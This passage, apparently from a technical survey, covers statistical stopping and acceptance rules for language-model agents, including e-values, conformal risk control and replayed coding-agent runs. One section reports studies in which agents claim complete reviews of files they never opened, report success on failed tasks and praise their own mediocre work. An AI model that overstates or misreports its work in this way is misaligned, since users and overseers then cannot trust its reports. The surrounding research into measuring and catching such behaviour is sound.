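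The procedure turns this comparison into an e-value using a betting game. Suppose the log contains 99 candidates that were wrong at round 3. The procedure mixes the new candidate's scores with theirs, and a gambler spreads $1 over the 100 entries without knowing which is new. The gambler receives 100 times the amount staked on the new entry. If the new candidate is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the 100 entries, so the expected payoff is at most $1. If it is right, its scores tend to stand out, and the gambler can win much more.

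The best stakes are proportional to the likelihood ratio L, which measures how much more probable a set of scores is for a right candidate than for a wrong one. With N logged wrong candidates, the e-value is

E = (N + 1) × L(new) / (L(new) + L(1) + … + L(N)).

In the example, a score above 90 gives an e-value of about 17 at round 3 and about 2 at round 40. The procedure has to estimate L from the log. A poor estimate makes the e-value less useful but doesn't invalidate it, because the calculation treats all N + 1 entries alike.

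The e-value can't exceed N + 1, since the gambler has only $1 to stake. A rule that requires an e-value of 500 therefore needs at least 499 logged wrong candidates from that round, however good the verifier is.

### Combining the evidence from all rounds

The agent now has one e-value per round and needs a rule for accepting candidates. Hegazy and colleagues use *online e-BH*, from Fischer, Xu and Ramdas's *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (2024). This rule limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted candidates that are wrong, counted as zero when the agent accepts nothing.

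The agent gives each round i a share γᵢ of the budget, with shares that add up to at most 1. It then looks for the largest k for which at least k candidates so far satisfy

Eᵢ ≥ 1 / (αγᵢk),

and accepts the candidates that meet this threshold. With a 10% budget spread evenly over 50 rounds, the threshold is 500/k. A single candidate needs an e-value of 500, but two candidates can both be accepted at 250, and five at 100.

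The proof is short. If the agent accepts a set of k candidates that includes a wrong candidate i, the rule implies that 1/k ≤ αγᵢEᵢ. The left-hand side is what this candidate adds to the share of accepted candidates that are wrong. Adding up over all wrong candidates gives

share wrong ≤ α × (sum of γᵢEᵢ over the wrong candidates).

Each wrong candidate's e-value averages at most 1, and the budget shares add up to at most 1, so the right-hand side averages at most α. The inequality holds for every accepted set at once, so the agent can stop at any point. The e-values don't need to be independent. If a similar rule uses p-values that can depend on one another in any way, Fischer and colleagues guarantee only a larger error limit, about 4.5 times as large for 50 candidates.

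Online e-BH can also accept a candidate that it didn't accept at first. Suppose a candidate at round 6 has an e-value of 300, which is too low to accept it on its own. If another candidate reaches 260 at round 20, both are above the 250 needed to accept two, and the agent accepts both. An older rule, e-LOND, makes a final decision on each candidate when it arrives, and it never accepts more candidates than online e-BH does. An agent has to save its earlier candidates to be able to use them if online e-BH accepts them later.

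### Calibrating the threshold

Requiring an e-value of 500 makes it hard for the agent to stop at the first good candidate, so Hegazy and colleagues multiply the budget shares by a scale λ. With λ = 16, the first acceptance requires an e-value of about 31 instead of 500. The proof above no longer guarantees a 10% limit, so a second set of labelled runs is needed to check that the larger scale is safe.

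They choose the scale with a form of *conformal risk control*, a general method for setting a threshold so that the expected loss on a new case stays within a limit. Here, each run's loss is the highest share of wrong candidates in its accepted set at any point up to stopping. If the agent stops at its first acceptance and accepts one candidate, the loss is 1 if that candidate is wrong and 0 otherwise. In its basic form, the method picks the largest scale for which

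(total loss on the n calibration runs + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new run. If the new run and the calibration runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, any of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to be the new one. The new run's expected loss is therefore the average over all of them. At a 10% limit, the total loss on the calibration runs can be at most 9 with 100 runs and 49 with 500.

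This basic method requires that a larger scale never reduces a run's loss, but stopping rules can break that condition. Suppose a correct candidate at round 3 has an e-value of 35, and a wrong one at round 8 has an e-value of 90. An agent that requires an e-value of 80 for a first acceptance rejects the correct candidate and later accepts the wrong one. A more lenient agent that requires only 30 accepts the correct candidate at round 3 and stops, so it has the lower loss.

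One solution is to count a run as failing at every scale above the first one where it fails, but this can rule out scales that are safe. Hegazy and colleagues propose an alternative called the *robust core*:

1. Go through the possible scales from highest to lowest, building up a set.
2. Charge each run its worst loss at any scale in the set.
3. Add a scale to the set only if the average charge stays within α.
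4. Since the new run's losses are unknown, find the scales that would enter the set whatever those losses were.
5. Use the highest of these scales. If there are none, accept nothing.

The charges can only rise as the set grows, which restores the condition that conformal risk control needs. Once the agent uses a calibrated scale, the guarantee comes from the calibration runs, but better e-values still let the agent accept more candidates within the same limit.

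### A simulated search and a protein-design task

Hegazy and colleagues first tested the procedure on a simulated search in which the verifier becomes misleading. Ten points lie on a circle, and one is the hidden target. A candidate is a location, and it is right if the target is the closest of the ten points. The verifier at first gives extra reward near the target, but over 50 rounds it gradually moves this reward to a neighbouring point. Each round, the generator tries 12 nearby locations and tends to choose one with a high score, so the chosen candidates can keep scoring well while they drift to the wrong point.

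The experiment ran 20 times, each time using 100 runs to construct e-values, 500 to choose the scale and 350 to measure errors. The agent stopped at its first acceptance, and the scale could be at most 16. With a 10% limit, the average loss was 8.2% with the robust core and 8.5% with the simpler solution. The robust core used more of its permitted error at higher limits.

Without scaling, the error was far below the limit, which is expected because 100 logged runs can't produce an e-value above 101. At the 10% level, the unscaled rule couldn't accept anything until at least five candidates had high e-values. The results for this test don't include how often each method accepted anything, so they show that the errors were limited but not how useful the accepted candidates were.

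The protein-design test is closer to real use. The task is to design a protein around a fixed fragment that has a useful function. Each round, a generative model proposes eight structures, four new and four developed from the previous round's best-scoring design. Another model suggests eight amino-acid sequences for each structure. ESMFold predicts how all 64 sequences would fold, and the best-scoring design becomes the round's candidate. The oracle, AlphaFold 3, then predicts the candidate's structure and labels the candidate right if the prediction closely matches the intended shape and has high confidence.

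Hegazy and colleagues collected 300 runs of 30 rounds for each of two generators, RFdiffusion and Proteina. They held out one run at a time, using 199 others for e-values and 100 for calibration. They tried error limits from 5% to 20% and let the agent collect 1, 5 or 10 designs. The share of wrong designs rose with the error limit and was similar for all three collection sizes. The procedure returned more designs when it was allowed more error or a larger collection.

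The 300 runs came from only ten design tasks, each with 30 combinations of lengths for the surrounding protein, so each held-out run had 29 closely related runs among the others. The test is evidence about new variations on familiar tasks, but an agent may do worse on an unfamiliar protein fragment.

### How many accepted results can be wrong

If the agent returns at most one candidate per run, the false discovery rate is the chance that it accepts something *and* is wrong. This is different from the chance that an accepted candidate is wrong. To get the second figure, divide the first by the share of runs that accept anything:

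| Runs that accept a candidate | Accepted candidates that may be wrong under a 10% limit |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% |

A user who sees only accepted candidates cares about the right-hand column. If the agent returns a result in only 20% of runs, half of those results could be wrong without exceeding the 10% limit. To keep the share of wrong results among those returned to 10% at the same acceptance rate, the operator would need a 2% limit. But a stricter limit usually lowers the acceptance rate too, so the operator has to count acceptances in labelled runs instead of assuming the rate stays at 20%.

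Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, make the same distinction for a cascade, which tries a cheap model first and passes questions it is unsure about to more expensive ones. If one model answers 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong, 20% of its accepted answers are wrong, but it adds only 2 percentage points to the whole system's error rate. They budget for the second figure because the system accepts an answer from at most one model per question, so the models' contributions add up exactly to the system's total.

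The method chooses confidence thresholds on some data, then checks each model's contribution on separate data. If any model exceeds its share, the system switches to a fallback. In tests with three models, every model passed this check, and the method accepted wrong answers on 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points fewer questions than a method with a single overall limit. But the total budget was 45%, which is too high to give much assurance about any individual answer.

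The 10% limit in Hegazy and colleagues' procedure is also an average over runs, not a limit for each kind of task. Acceptances on hard tasks can be wrong much more often if those on easy tasks are nearly always right.

Hegazy and colleagues state two further restrictions. The logged and new runs must be exchangeable, so a log may stop being valid when the operator changes the model, the prompt or the mix of tasks. The procedure also covers only a single sequence of candidates, so a search that branches, abandons some branches and merges others would need a new proof. The limit on false acceptances also doesn't cover launching several runs on the same task and keeping whichever accepts first, because it applies to each run separately.

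### Stopping runs that are likely to fail

An agent can also use the verifier's scores to abandon a run. It then needs to limit the opposite error, abandoning a run that would have succeeded. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) test the hypothesis that a run will succeed by collecting evidence against it after each step.

They measure this evidence as a ratio: the probability of the scores so far in failing runs divided by their probability in successful ones. If this ratio were known exactly, it would be an e-process, and stopping runs when it reached 1/α would stop at most a share α of successful runs. In practice, they estimate the ratio with a simple classifier for each step, and errors in the estimate can break this guarantee. They therefore record the highest ratio reached in each of a separate set of successful runs, then choose a threshold that, with high confidence,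 at most a share α of successful runs would exceed.

To limit false alarms to 10% overall, Sadhuka and colleagues allow 9% for the threshold itself and 1% for the chance that the calibration runs were misleading. With these settings, the method needs at least 49 successful runs, and with fewer it never stops a run.

They tested it on six collections of mathematics problems and factual questions with three agents. These are the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with a 40% limit on false alarms:

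| Rule | Successful runs stopped by mistake | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, unadjusted | 60% | 84% |
| Verifier's score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| Estimated e-process with a fixed threshold | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Among the rules that kept within the limit, E-valuator stopped the most failing runs. However, that limit doesn't apply to false acceptances. If half of all runs would succeed, then at these rates about 24% of the runs it lets finish are wrong. Sadhuka and colleagues note that the operator can swap the two hypotheses to limit the share of failing runs that go undetected.

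E-valuator's token savings were modest. On MATH, it used 84% of the original tokens and reduced accuracy from 57% to 49%. Skipping a random 16% of the problems would save about as many tokens and leave accuracy at about 48%. The best reported result was 90% of the original accuracy for 80% of the tokens, on one dataset.

### Limiting failures on a single stream of outputs

A hospital that uses a language model to answer clinical questions may have a contract requiring that at most 5% of released answers fail a rule-based check. The limit must hold for that hospital's own answers, not as an average over many hospitals, even though its model may change every week. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, propose a method for this case that doesn't need exchangeable runs.

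The operator releases an answer only if the model's confidence passes a threshold, which the operator chooses from 15 options. For each option, a separate imaginary gambler wins money when an answer that the threshold would release passes the check, and loses money when one fails. Once a gambler has won enough, the operator treats that gambler's threshold as safe. The operator uses the most permissive safe threshold and releases nothing until there is one.

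The gamblers share an error budget, and the method reserves part of it for restarts when conditions change. If the total budget is 5%, the first safe threshold requires a wealth of about 490. With a 5% limit on failures, each passed check raises a gambler's wealth by at most 2.6%, so the operator needs at least 239 passes without a failure to reach that level. At the stake that produces the 2.6% gain, a single failure halves the gambler's wealth.

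The guarantee covers the share of *released* answers that fail, so releasing few answers can't make a high error rate among them look low, as it can in the table above. It holds at every moment with high probability, within a margin that shrinks as the operator releases more answers. It requires that less confident answers fail at least as often as more confident ones, and that the failure rate doesn't change too quickly between restarts.

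Khosravi and Huo tested the method on eight collections of questions from medicine, law, finance and other fields. At the main error limits, between 5% and 25%, it released 53% of answers on average and never exceeded the limit. In five tests where the model kept training on its own correct answers, the method again stayed within the limit and released at least half the answers. Standard conformal risk control also stayed within the limit on the eight collections but released nothing on six of them.

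When Khosravi and Huo arranged the questions to make the failure rate change sharply, the method still never exceeded the limit, but it released nothing in 9 of 16 tests. The abstract's claim that the method avoids such refusals in every test is therefore too strong. All the tests used checks with definite answers, not language-model judges. An operator who can run such a check before releasing an answer could withhold every answer that fails, so the method is most useful when the check results arrive after release.

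### Dividing a budget over a chain of steps

In a long task, an agent often accepts one result and builds the next step on it. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) uses a standard calculation to show that if ten steps are each right 95% of the time, independently of one another, all ten are right about 60% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that even at 99% per step, the chance that every step is right falls below half at 69 steps.

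Real steps are not independent. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of short tasks on average. If steps were independent, it would complete about 35% of chains of 20, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap arose because chain grading skipped some intermediate checks, but the agents also seemed to cope better than the calculation assumes. Dependence can also make success less likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which a coding agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit.

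An agent can divide an error budget among steps even if their errors aren't independent. To keep the chance of any wrong acceptance in ten steps at or below 5%, it can allow 0.5% for each. It can also divide the budget unequally, so if nine steps have formal checks that can meet a 0.1% limit, the tenth can have 4.1%. Each limit has to hold for the inputs the step receives within the chain, so an operator should calibrate it on logs of complete tasks.

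Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, study an agent that checks each step and retries from the last accepted result after a rejection. If no later step repairs a mistake, and the agent needs all N steps to be right with probability 1 − δ, the worst-case error among the results it accepts at each step has to be below

1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N).

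For ten steps and δ = 5%, this is 0.51%, so the equal split of 0.5% is almost exact. As with independent attempts at a single task, extra retries raise the chance of a pass without making that pass more reliable.

In one example, an agent has 100 steps and up to 12 attempts at each. Half of all attempts fail the check, and 0.02% of accepted results are wrong. The agent completes every step correctly at least 95.6% of the time. It averages fewer than 200 attempts, out of a maximum of 1,200.

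A chain can also end early because one step accepts nothing, so low acceptance rates are a problem here too. If each of ten steps independently accepts a result 90% of the time, only 35% of tasks finish. Limiting wrong acceptances to 5% of all tasks then still allows them in up to 14% of finished tasks.

Voting is one way to reach a very low error rate at each step. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that the number of samples needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, as long as the right answer is the most common one by some margin at every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses a version that stops when one answer is k votes ahead. If each vote is independently right 90% of the time and there is only one possible wrong answer, the agent needs a lead of three votes to have a 90% chance of getting all of ten steps right, and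 a lead of eight for a million steps. Requiring a larger lead doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

As with repeated repairs to one candidate, checking and repairing each step can help or hurt. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* supposes that a step is right with probability p. The check catches a share c of errors, and the agent fixes a share r of those. The check also flags a share f of correct steps, and the agent breaks a share b of these while trying to fix them. The step's new reliability is

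p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr.

Suppose each step is correct with probability p = 95%, the check catches 60% of errors, and the agent fixes half of the errors caught. If the check also flags 5% of correct steps and the agent breaks a fifth of those, each step's reliability rises to 95.55%, and the chance of getting ten steps right rises from 60% to 63%. If the check flags 10% of correct steps instead, that chance falls from 60% to 57%.

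## Deciding when a working agent has finished its task

A language-model agent usually stops when the model issues a submit command or writes a closing message, or when it reaches a limit on steps or spending. An operator can add a simple rule, such as submitting a patch as soon as the agent's own tests pass. The operator can work out from recorded runs how much such a rule would have saved and how many more tasks the agent would have failed.

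### Replaying recorded runs

Yang and colleagues re-executed the commands from each recorded run in order, starting from the original code. After each command, they recorded what the agent had spent so far and scored any new version of the patch with the hidden tests.

This record is enough to test any rule that only ends a run or goes back to an earlier patch, because the agent sees the same outputs and issues the same commands until the rule acts. A new prompt would change those commands, so testing one requires new runs. The replayed final patch matched the original in 4,009 of 4,012 runs, although this doesn't prove that every intermediate version matched.

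Most of the results concern Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, in mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent, two software frameworks that pass the model's commands to the computer and return the output. In mini-SWE-agent, the model saw its own tests pass in 60% of runs. It then issued about 18 more commands, mostly for further tests, new test scripts and cleanup. These commands made up 42% of the cost of those runs, and at least 80% of the time the model ended up submitting the patch it already had. In SWE-agent, it saw its tests pass in 90% of runs, and 66% of the cost of those runs came afterwards.

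If a stopping rule had access to the hidden results but could stop a run only when the agent's tests passed, it would save 25% of the cost in mini-SWE-agent and 57% in SWE-agent without losing any solved tasks. If it could stop a run at any point, it would save 75% in mini-SWE-agent. Nearly half of that would come from abandoning the 30% of runs that never succeed, so recognizing a hopeless run may save about as much as recognizing a finished one.

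### One pass or two

The "twice passed" rule, which waits for two passes on an unchanged patch, cut cost by 22.8% in a replication on 386 new runs, while the share of tasks solved fell by 1.0 percentage point. Yang and colleagues had decided in advance, in a dated internal log, to call the rule safe only if the 95% confidence interval for this change stayed above −2 points. The interval extended below −2, so the experiment did not establish *non-inferiority*, which means being worse by no more than an agreed margin. The rule may well be harmless, but the data are also compatible with a loss of more than 2 points.

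The rule had passed this test under the original scoring, which overlooked some of the agent's changes and gave an estimate of zero. The replication also reused the 193 tasks from earlier tests of the rule, so it is stronger evidence about new runs than about new tasks.

Stopping at the first pass saved 24% to 31% but lowered the success rate by up to 3.9 points. Waiting for another pass is worthwhile if a solved task is worth more than the extra tokens needed to get it, which is the same comparison as for a reservation value. If waiting adds 20,000 tokens per run and raises the success rate by 1 point, each extra solved task takes 2 million tokens. In SWE-agent, each further pass up to the fourth raised the success rate by 0.6 to 2.6 points, and each extra solved task took 0.8 to 8.4 million tokens. In mini-SWE-agent, waiting was rarely worth the extra tokens.

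### Why the same rule helps one agent and harms another

If a rule submits the agent's current patch, it can change the outcome only when the agent would have gone on to change that patch. Yang and colleagues write the effect on the share of tasks solved as

change in success = −r × u × δ.

Here r is the share of runs that the rule stops, and u is the share of those stopped runs in which the patch would later have changed. The net repair per change, δ, is the share of those changes that would have fixed a wrong patch minus the share that would have broken a correct one.

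Here are three invented agents, with 1,000 runs each:

| Agent | Runs stopped | Patch would have changed | Later repairs | Later breakages | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 60 | 9 | 3 | −0.6 points |
| B | 900 | 360 | 54 | 18 | −3.6 points |
| C | 400 | 100 | 8 | 18 | +1.0 point |

For agent A, r is 0.6, u is 0.1 and δ is (9 − 3)/60 = 0.1, so the change is −0.006. Agent B's later edits are no better than A's on average, but B makes them far more often, and stopping it early loses six times as many tasks. Agent C breaks more patches than it repairs, so stopping it early improves its results.

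The real agents differed in the same ways. After the point where "twice passed" would have stopped it, Qwen3.6-27B changed its patch 40% of the time in SWE-agent and 10% of the time in mini-SWE-agent. The net repair per change was nearly the same, at 0.08 in SWE-agent and 0.07 in mini-SWE-agent. The rule stopped 88% of runs in SWE-agent, so it lowered success by 0.88 × 0.40 × 0.08, or 2.8 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the net repair was −0.18, and stopping raised success by 0.9 points.

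An operator can measure r and u from ordinary runs but needs the oracle to measure δ. Yang and colleagues tried to avoid the oracle by using δ from other agents. Their predictions were somewhat closer than those of simpler methods, but the difference was not significant, and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash the δ taken from other agents had the wrong sign.

The formula compares a stopped run with the same run carried to its end, which can make a rule look safer than it is. The hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs that the rules stopped. The formula doesn't penalize most of these stops, because the agent would have submitted a wrong patch anyway, but they are still false acceptances for whoever receives the patch. "Twice passed" saves money on an agent whose error rate the operator already accepts, but it doesn't reduce that rate.

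The rules rarely applied to Qwen3-Coder, two Gemma models and GLM-4.7-Flash. The library's tests passed in at most 6% of their runs, often because these models checked their patches with their own scripts. Yang and colleagues then counted a script that ran without errors as a pass. Stopping at the first such pass saved 12.2% with one of the Gemma models and raised success by 2.2 points, but it lowered success by 8.7 points with Qwen3.6-27B.

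### Agents that ignore their own judgments

Letting an agent decide when it is done can keep it working longer than necessary. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B, at its first passing test, whether to submit. It agreed in 6% to 7% of 439 cases. In 61% to 72% of the cases where it continued, the patch already passed the hidden tests. An instruction to submit once the relevant tests passed saved only 8.4%.

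In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured an agent's judgment of its evidence separately from what it did next. Their agents answered questions using a search tool over ten paragraphs and could take at most eight actions. In some conditions the tool failed and returned paragraphs about something else. After each result, the researchers asked the model whether the result was useful, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the question didn't affect the run.

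The models that researchers questioned rated a failing tool's results as useless 97% to 100% of the time, but mostly kept searching. After five such ratings in a row, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7% of questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on only one of 284. When the researchers made it answer at that point using the information it already had, it got 114 right.

An agent that stops at a sensible moment may be responding to the number of steps it has taken rather than to the evidence. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared decisions made at the same step in two groups. In the first, the agent had judged every result useless. In the second, its latest result was useless but an earlier one had helped. An agent that stops because useless results have accumulated should answer more often in the first group. Without intervention, the four open models answered slightly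 less often in that group.

More information in the prompt changed when the agents stopped, but seldom made them base that decision on the evidence. Permission to answer from memory led Qwen3-8B to answer before seeing any real results on 55% of the questions where the tool recovered after three failures. Stating a budget made the three smaller models wait until their last action to answer. When the researchers doubled the budget, these models answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and gained nothing. Showing the models a running count of useless results didn't help them use that evidence to decide when to stop either. When the prompt told them to answer after five useless results, two of the four open models partly followed the rule.

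Finally, the researchers built the rule into the software. After five useless verdicts in a row, the agent could do nothing except answer. These are the shares of correct answers, averaged over six patterns of tool failure and recovery:

| Model | No rule | Stated budget | Enforced rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% | 33.7% |
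| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 57.2% | 57.8% |

The enforced rule helped every model tested, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. A stated budget worked about as well for most models and much better for Qwen2.5-7B, whose main fault was answering too early. The enforced rule's advantage is that its stopping point doesn't change with the budget, so a larger budget doesn't just lead to more useless searches.

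A limit of five useless results suits this experiment, in which a failing tool either recovered after at most three bad results or never recovered. If tools recover more slowly, the rule can end the search just before the tool starts working again. The scoring also treats a wrong answer the same as no answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 114 correct answers and 170 wrong ones, so a user who minds a wrong answer as much as they value a right one would have preferred no answers at all. For that user, the rule should make the agent report that the search failed after five useless results.

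Training may work where instructions fail. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on its own runs, cut off at the point where "twice passed" would have stopped them. Over six repetitions of the training, the model stopped by itself and saved 30%, while its success rate fell by 1.2 points on average. The change in success rate ranged from −3.1 to +1.2 points, so the effect on quality is again uncertain.

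In *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026) trained search agents with messages that interrupted a run. After several searches in a row with little new or helpful content, the agent was told to stop. If it tried to stop while its searches were still useful and it had little confidence in the right answer, which was available to the training program, it was told to search once more. The messages became rarer during training and were gone by the end. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 41.1% accuracy on seven sets of questions, compared with 38.0% when trained without the messages. Accuracy alone can't establish that the agent learned to stop based on the evidence, but the comparison at equal steps by Zhang and colleagues would be a good way to test this.

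### When to ask a person

An agent that lacks a piece of information can look for it or ask. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, work out when to switch. Let p be the chance that the answer is somewhere in the records, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

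With p = 60% and α = 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success. If the searches keep failing, the chance falls to 21% for the second, then 14%, 8%, 4% and 2%.

Suppose the agent is waiting for a person to answer its question. Each period of delay carries a penalty of 1, the person's time to answer carries a penalty of 1, and each search carries a penalty of 0.1. The person is available half the time, so the expected wait is two periods. A successful search avoids a total penalty of 3 for the wait and the person's time, so another search is worthwhile while its chance of success is above 0.1/3, or 3.3%. The agent should therefore keep searching until five searches have failed, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

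When the agent should send its question depends on the penalty assigned to the interruption. If the penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately and search while it waits. At 3, it should ask after one failed search, and at 8, after three failed searches. Further searching has no value if no search can succeed, as when Chen and colleagues' agents met a folder that only an administrator could unlock.

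An agent with other work to do should often ask sooner, because the person can answer while it works, whereas a search takes time away from that work. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the records have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and a single search would settle whether they do. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, but one with a unit of other work left should ask at once. Asking at once raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, but it is still better overall. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it manages its work.

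If several agents send questions to the same person, no score calculated from each task alone gives the best order for answering them. For example, task A is urgent but the records probably contain its answer, while task B is less urgent and its answer is probably not there. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C that only the person can resolve, B should come first, because A's agent will probably find the answer itself and leave the person free for C. Wang and colleagues account for how the tasks in each pair delay each other, and in simulations their method's losses were 18% to 31% lower than those of three common rules. They assume that the person's answers are always correct and that p and α are known, though the agent would have to estimate both from past tasks.

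Asking also lets an agent defer an action that has weak support. Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, illustrate this without an experiment, using a flood-rescue plan that has a high predicted chance of success but comes from a model whose own scores indicate that the situation is unlike its training data. The system holds the plan, sends a drone to look, and revises only the part of the route affected by the new image. How long an agent holds back should depend on the possible damage, and *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in which an agent should halt, separates actions that only produce information from irreversible ones.

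An agent also needs a comparison to decide when to give up. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a model abandons its reasoning the first time the estimated value of continuing falls below the reward for abstaining. This can be too hasty if the estimate assumes that the model will continue to the end. Suppose abstaining earns 0.5 and continuing to the end earns 0.45 on average, but the next step will reveal whether this attempt earns 0.9 or nothing, with equal chances. An agent that takes one more step and then decides can expect 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, minus the penalty for the extra step.

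### Declaring success too early

An agent that keeps testing a finished patch can also report success on unfinished work. Which mistake it makes often depends on what it can check. A coding agent can rerun a test suite, but a request usually includes requirements that no test covers.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the Tara Research Team (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and compared their final reports with records of which files they had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those runs, it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files, so more than half of all reports were misleading. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything.

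In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the false claims collected overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported that it was done. But the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a branch in a different copy of the project, so the changes never reached the pull request. Rerunning the tests would not have revealed this.

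*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, includes a case in which the user asked the agent to check that its work was complete. The agent said it had reviewed everything and that all ten items were complete. The user then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

Agents often claim success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) covers tasks in simulated personal apps, whose databases record what the agent actually did. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success, and the rate ranged from 13% to 89% across models. Language models used as judges also mistook failures for successes, because they took a confident closing message as evidence that the work was complete. A judge therefore needs to check the files or the database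 as well as the agent's account.

Some agents' success claims are more reliable than others'. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents wrote programs to control a robot arm and had to say whether each attempt had worked. The results for three of them, with 75 attempts each, imply that about 5% of one agent's success claims were wrong, compared with about 27% for each of the other two.

Developers have responded by giving the decision to a second agent. An engineer at Anthropic wrote in 2026 that agents asked to grade their own work tended to praise it, even when it was plainly mediocre. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, also tended to stop early as its context window, the text it can take in at once, filled up. The engineer added a separate evaluator that used the finished application as a person would. Before coding each piece of work, the coding agent and the evaluator agreed on what would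 count as done. One piece, a level editor for a game maker, had 27 criteria. If any part of the evaluator's grade fell below a fixed threshold, the work went back to the coding agent.

In one developer's uncontrolled comparison, a single agent built a game that didn't respond to the controls, while the full system built a working one from the same prompt at more than 20 times the cost. The evaluator took several rounds of tuning because at first it found real faults but approved the work anyway. With a newer, stronger model, the developer found the evaluator worth its cost only on tasks that the model couldn't do reliably alone.

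VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a new command that uses one agent to do the work and another to decide whether it is finished. A commentator in the article recommended this setup for tasks whose end state a program can verify, such as fixing a failing test suite, and recommended leaving the decision to a human where design matters.

A separate judge can also be too strict. Yang and colleagues gave a fresh copy of Qwen3.6-27B the bug report, the patch and the passing test. It asked for more work on 160 of 272 patches that already passed the hidden tests. It saved 14.0% of the cost, compared with 20.8% for "twice passed" on the same runs. An operator can't tell whether a judge is too lenient or too strict without trying it on labelled examples.

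### Choosing and checking a rule before use

An operator with recorded runs and an oracle can choose a stopping rule as follows:

1. Before collecting runs, define a finished task by its results, such as a change on the right branch or a form that saves. Decide how much worse a wrong result is than an unfinished one.
2. Run the agent on typical tasks without the new rule. Save every version of its work, everything it saw and the cost so far.
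3. Replay a few simple rules, using only what the agent knew at each moment. Count how often each rule would have stopped a run and how often the work changed afterwards.
4. Have the oracle score the stopped and final versions wherever they differ. Record repairs and breakages separately.
5. Score a sample of the remaining stopped versions too, to find out how many accepted results would be wrong.
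6. Choose a rule on some tasks and test it on others, keeping all runs of a task in the same group. Fix the largest acceptable loss in advance, and require the whole confidence interval to stay within it.
7. Use the rule on most new work, but let a random share of runs continue to the end. Repeat the check after any change to the model, prompt, framework or type of task.

Step 4 can take little work. For agent A in the invented example, it covers only 60 of the 1,000 runs. Comparing two endings of the same run also removes most of the random variation. For "twice passed" in mini-SWE-agent, Yang and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point change takes 56 tasks with two runs each. Detecting the same change in a fine-tuned agent, which needs new runs, takes 1,184 tasks, more than SWE-bench Verified contains.

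A strict limit on spoiled runs can remove most of the saving. Using their original scoring, Yang and colleagues chose how many passes to wait for by requiring 95% confidence that stopping would spoil at most 2% of runs. This led them to wait for four passes, which saved only 4% in mini-SWE-agent. The same choice saved 32% in SWE-agent, because the agent ran its tests many more times.

A hard limit on steps or spending belongs in the software that runs the agent, set well above the point where the evidence-based rule normally stops it, to end runs that the rule misses. Yang and colleagues tested a published rule that ends a run once it is longer than 75% of past runs, again with the original scoring. It saved 13% to 21% of the cost but lowered the success rate by 8 to 16 points. Submitting the current patch at the limit reduced the loss to at most 4.3 points. "Twice passed" lost less than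 3 points for a similar saving, because a cap ignores whether the patch works and "twice passed" does not.

To choose a limit, the operator can count, for each possible cutoff, how many recorded runs reached a correct result only after it. The recorded runs have to be longer than any limit being considered, or they won't include the late successes. Irreversible actions need a separate limit that applies before the agent takes them.

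*CodeActionBench* counts attempts without a claim separately from wrong claims, because the agent's verdict is unknown when it is forced to stop. Operators should also count runs that hit the limit separately. The software can save the last version that passed its checks, label it unfinished, and give it to a person with a list of what the agent tried.

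## Reporting a result found by trying many analyses

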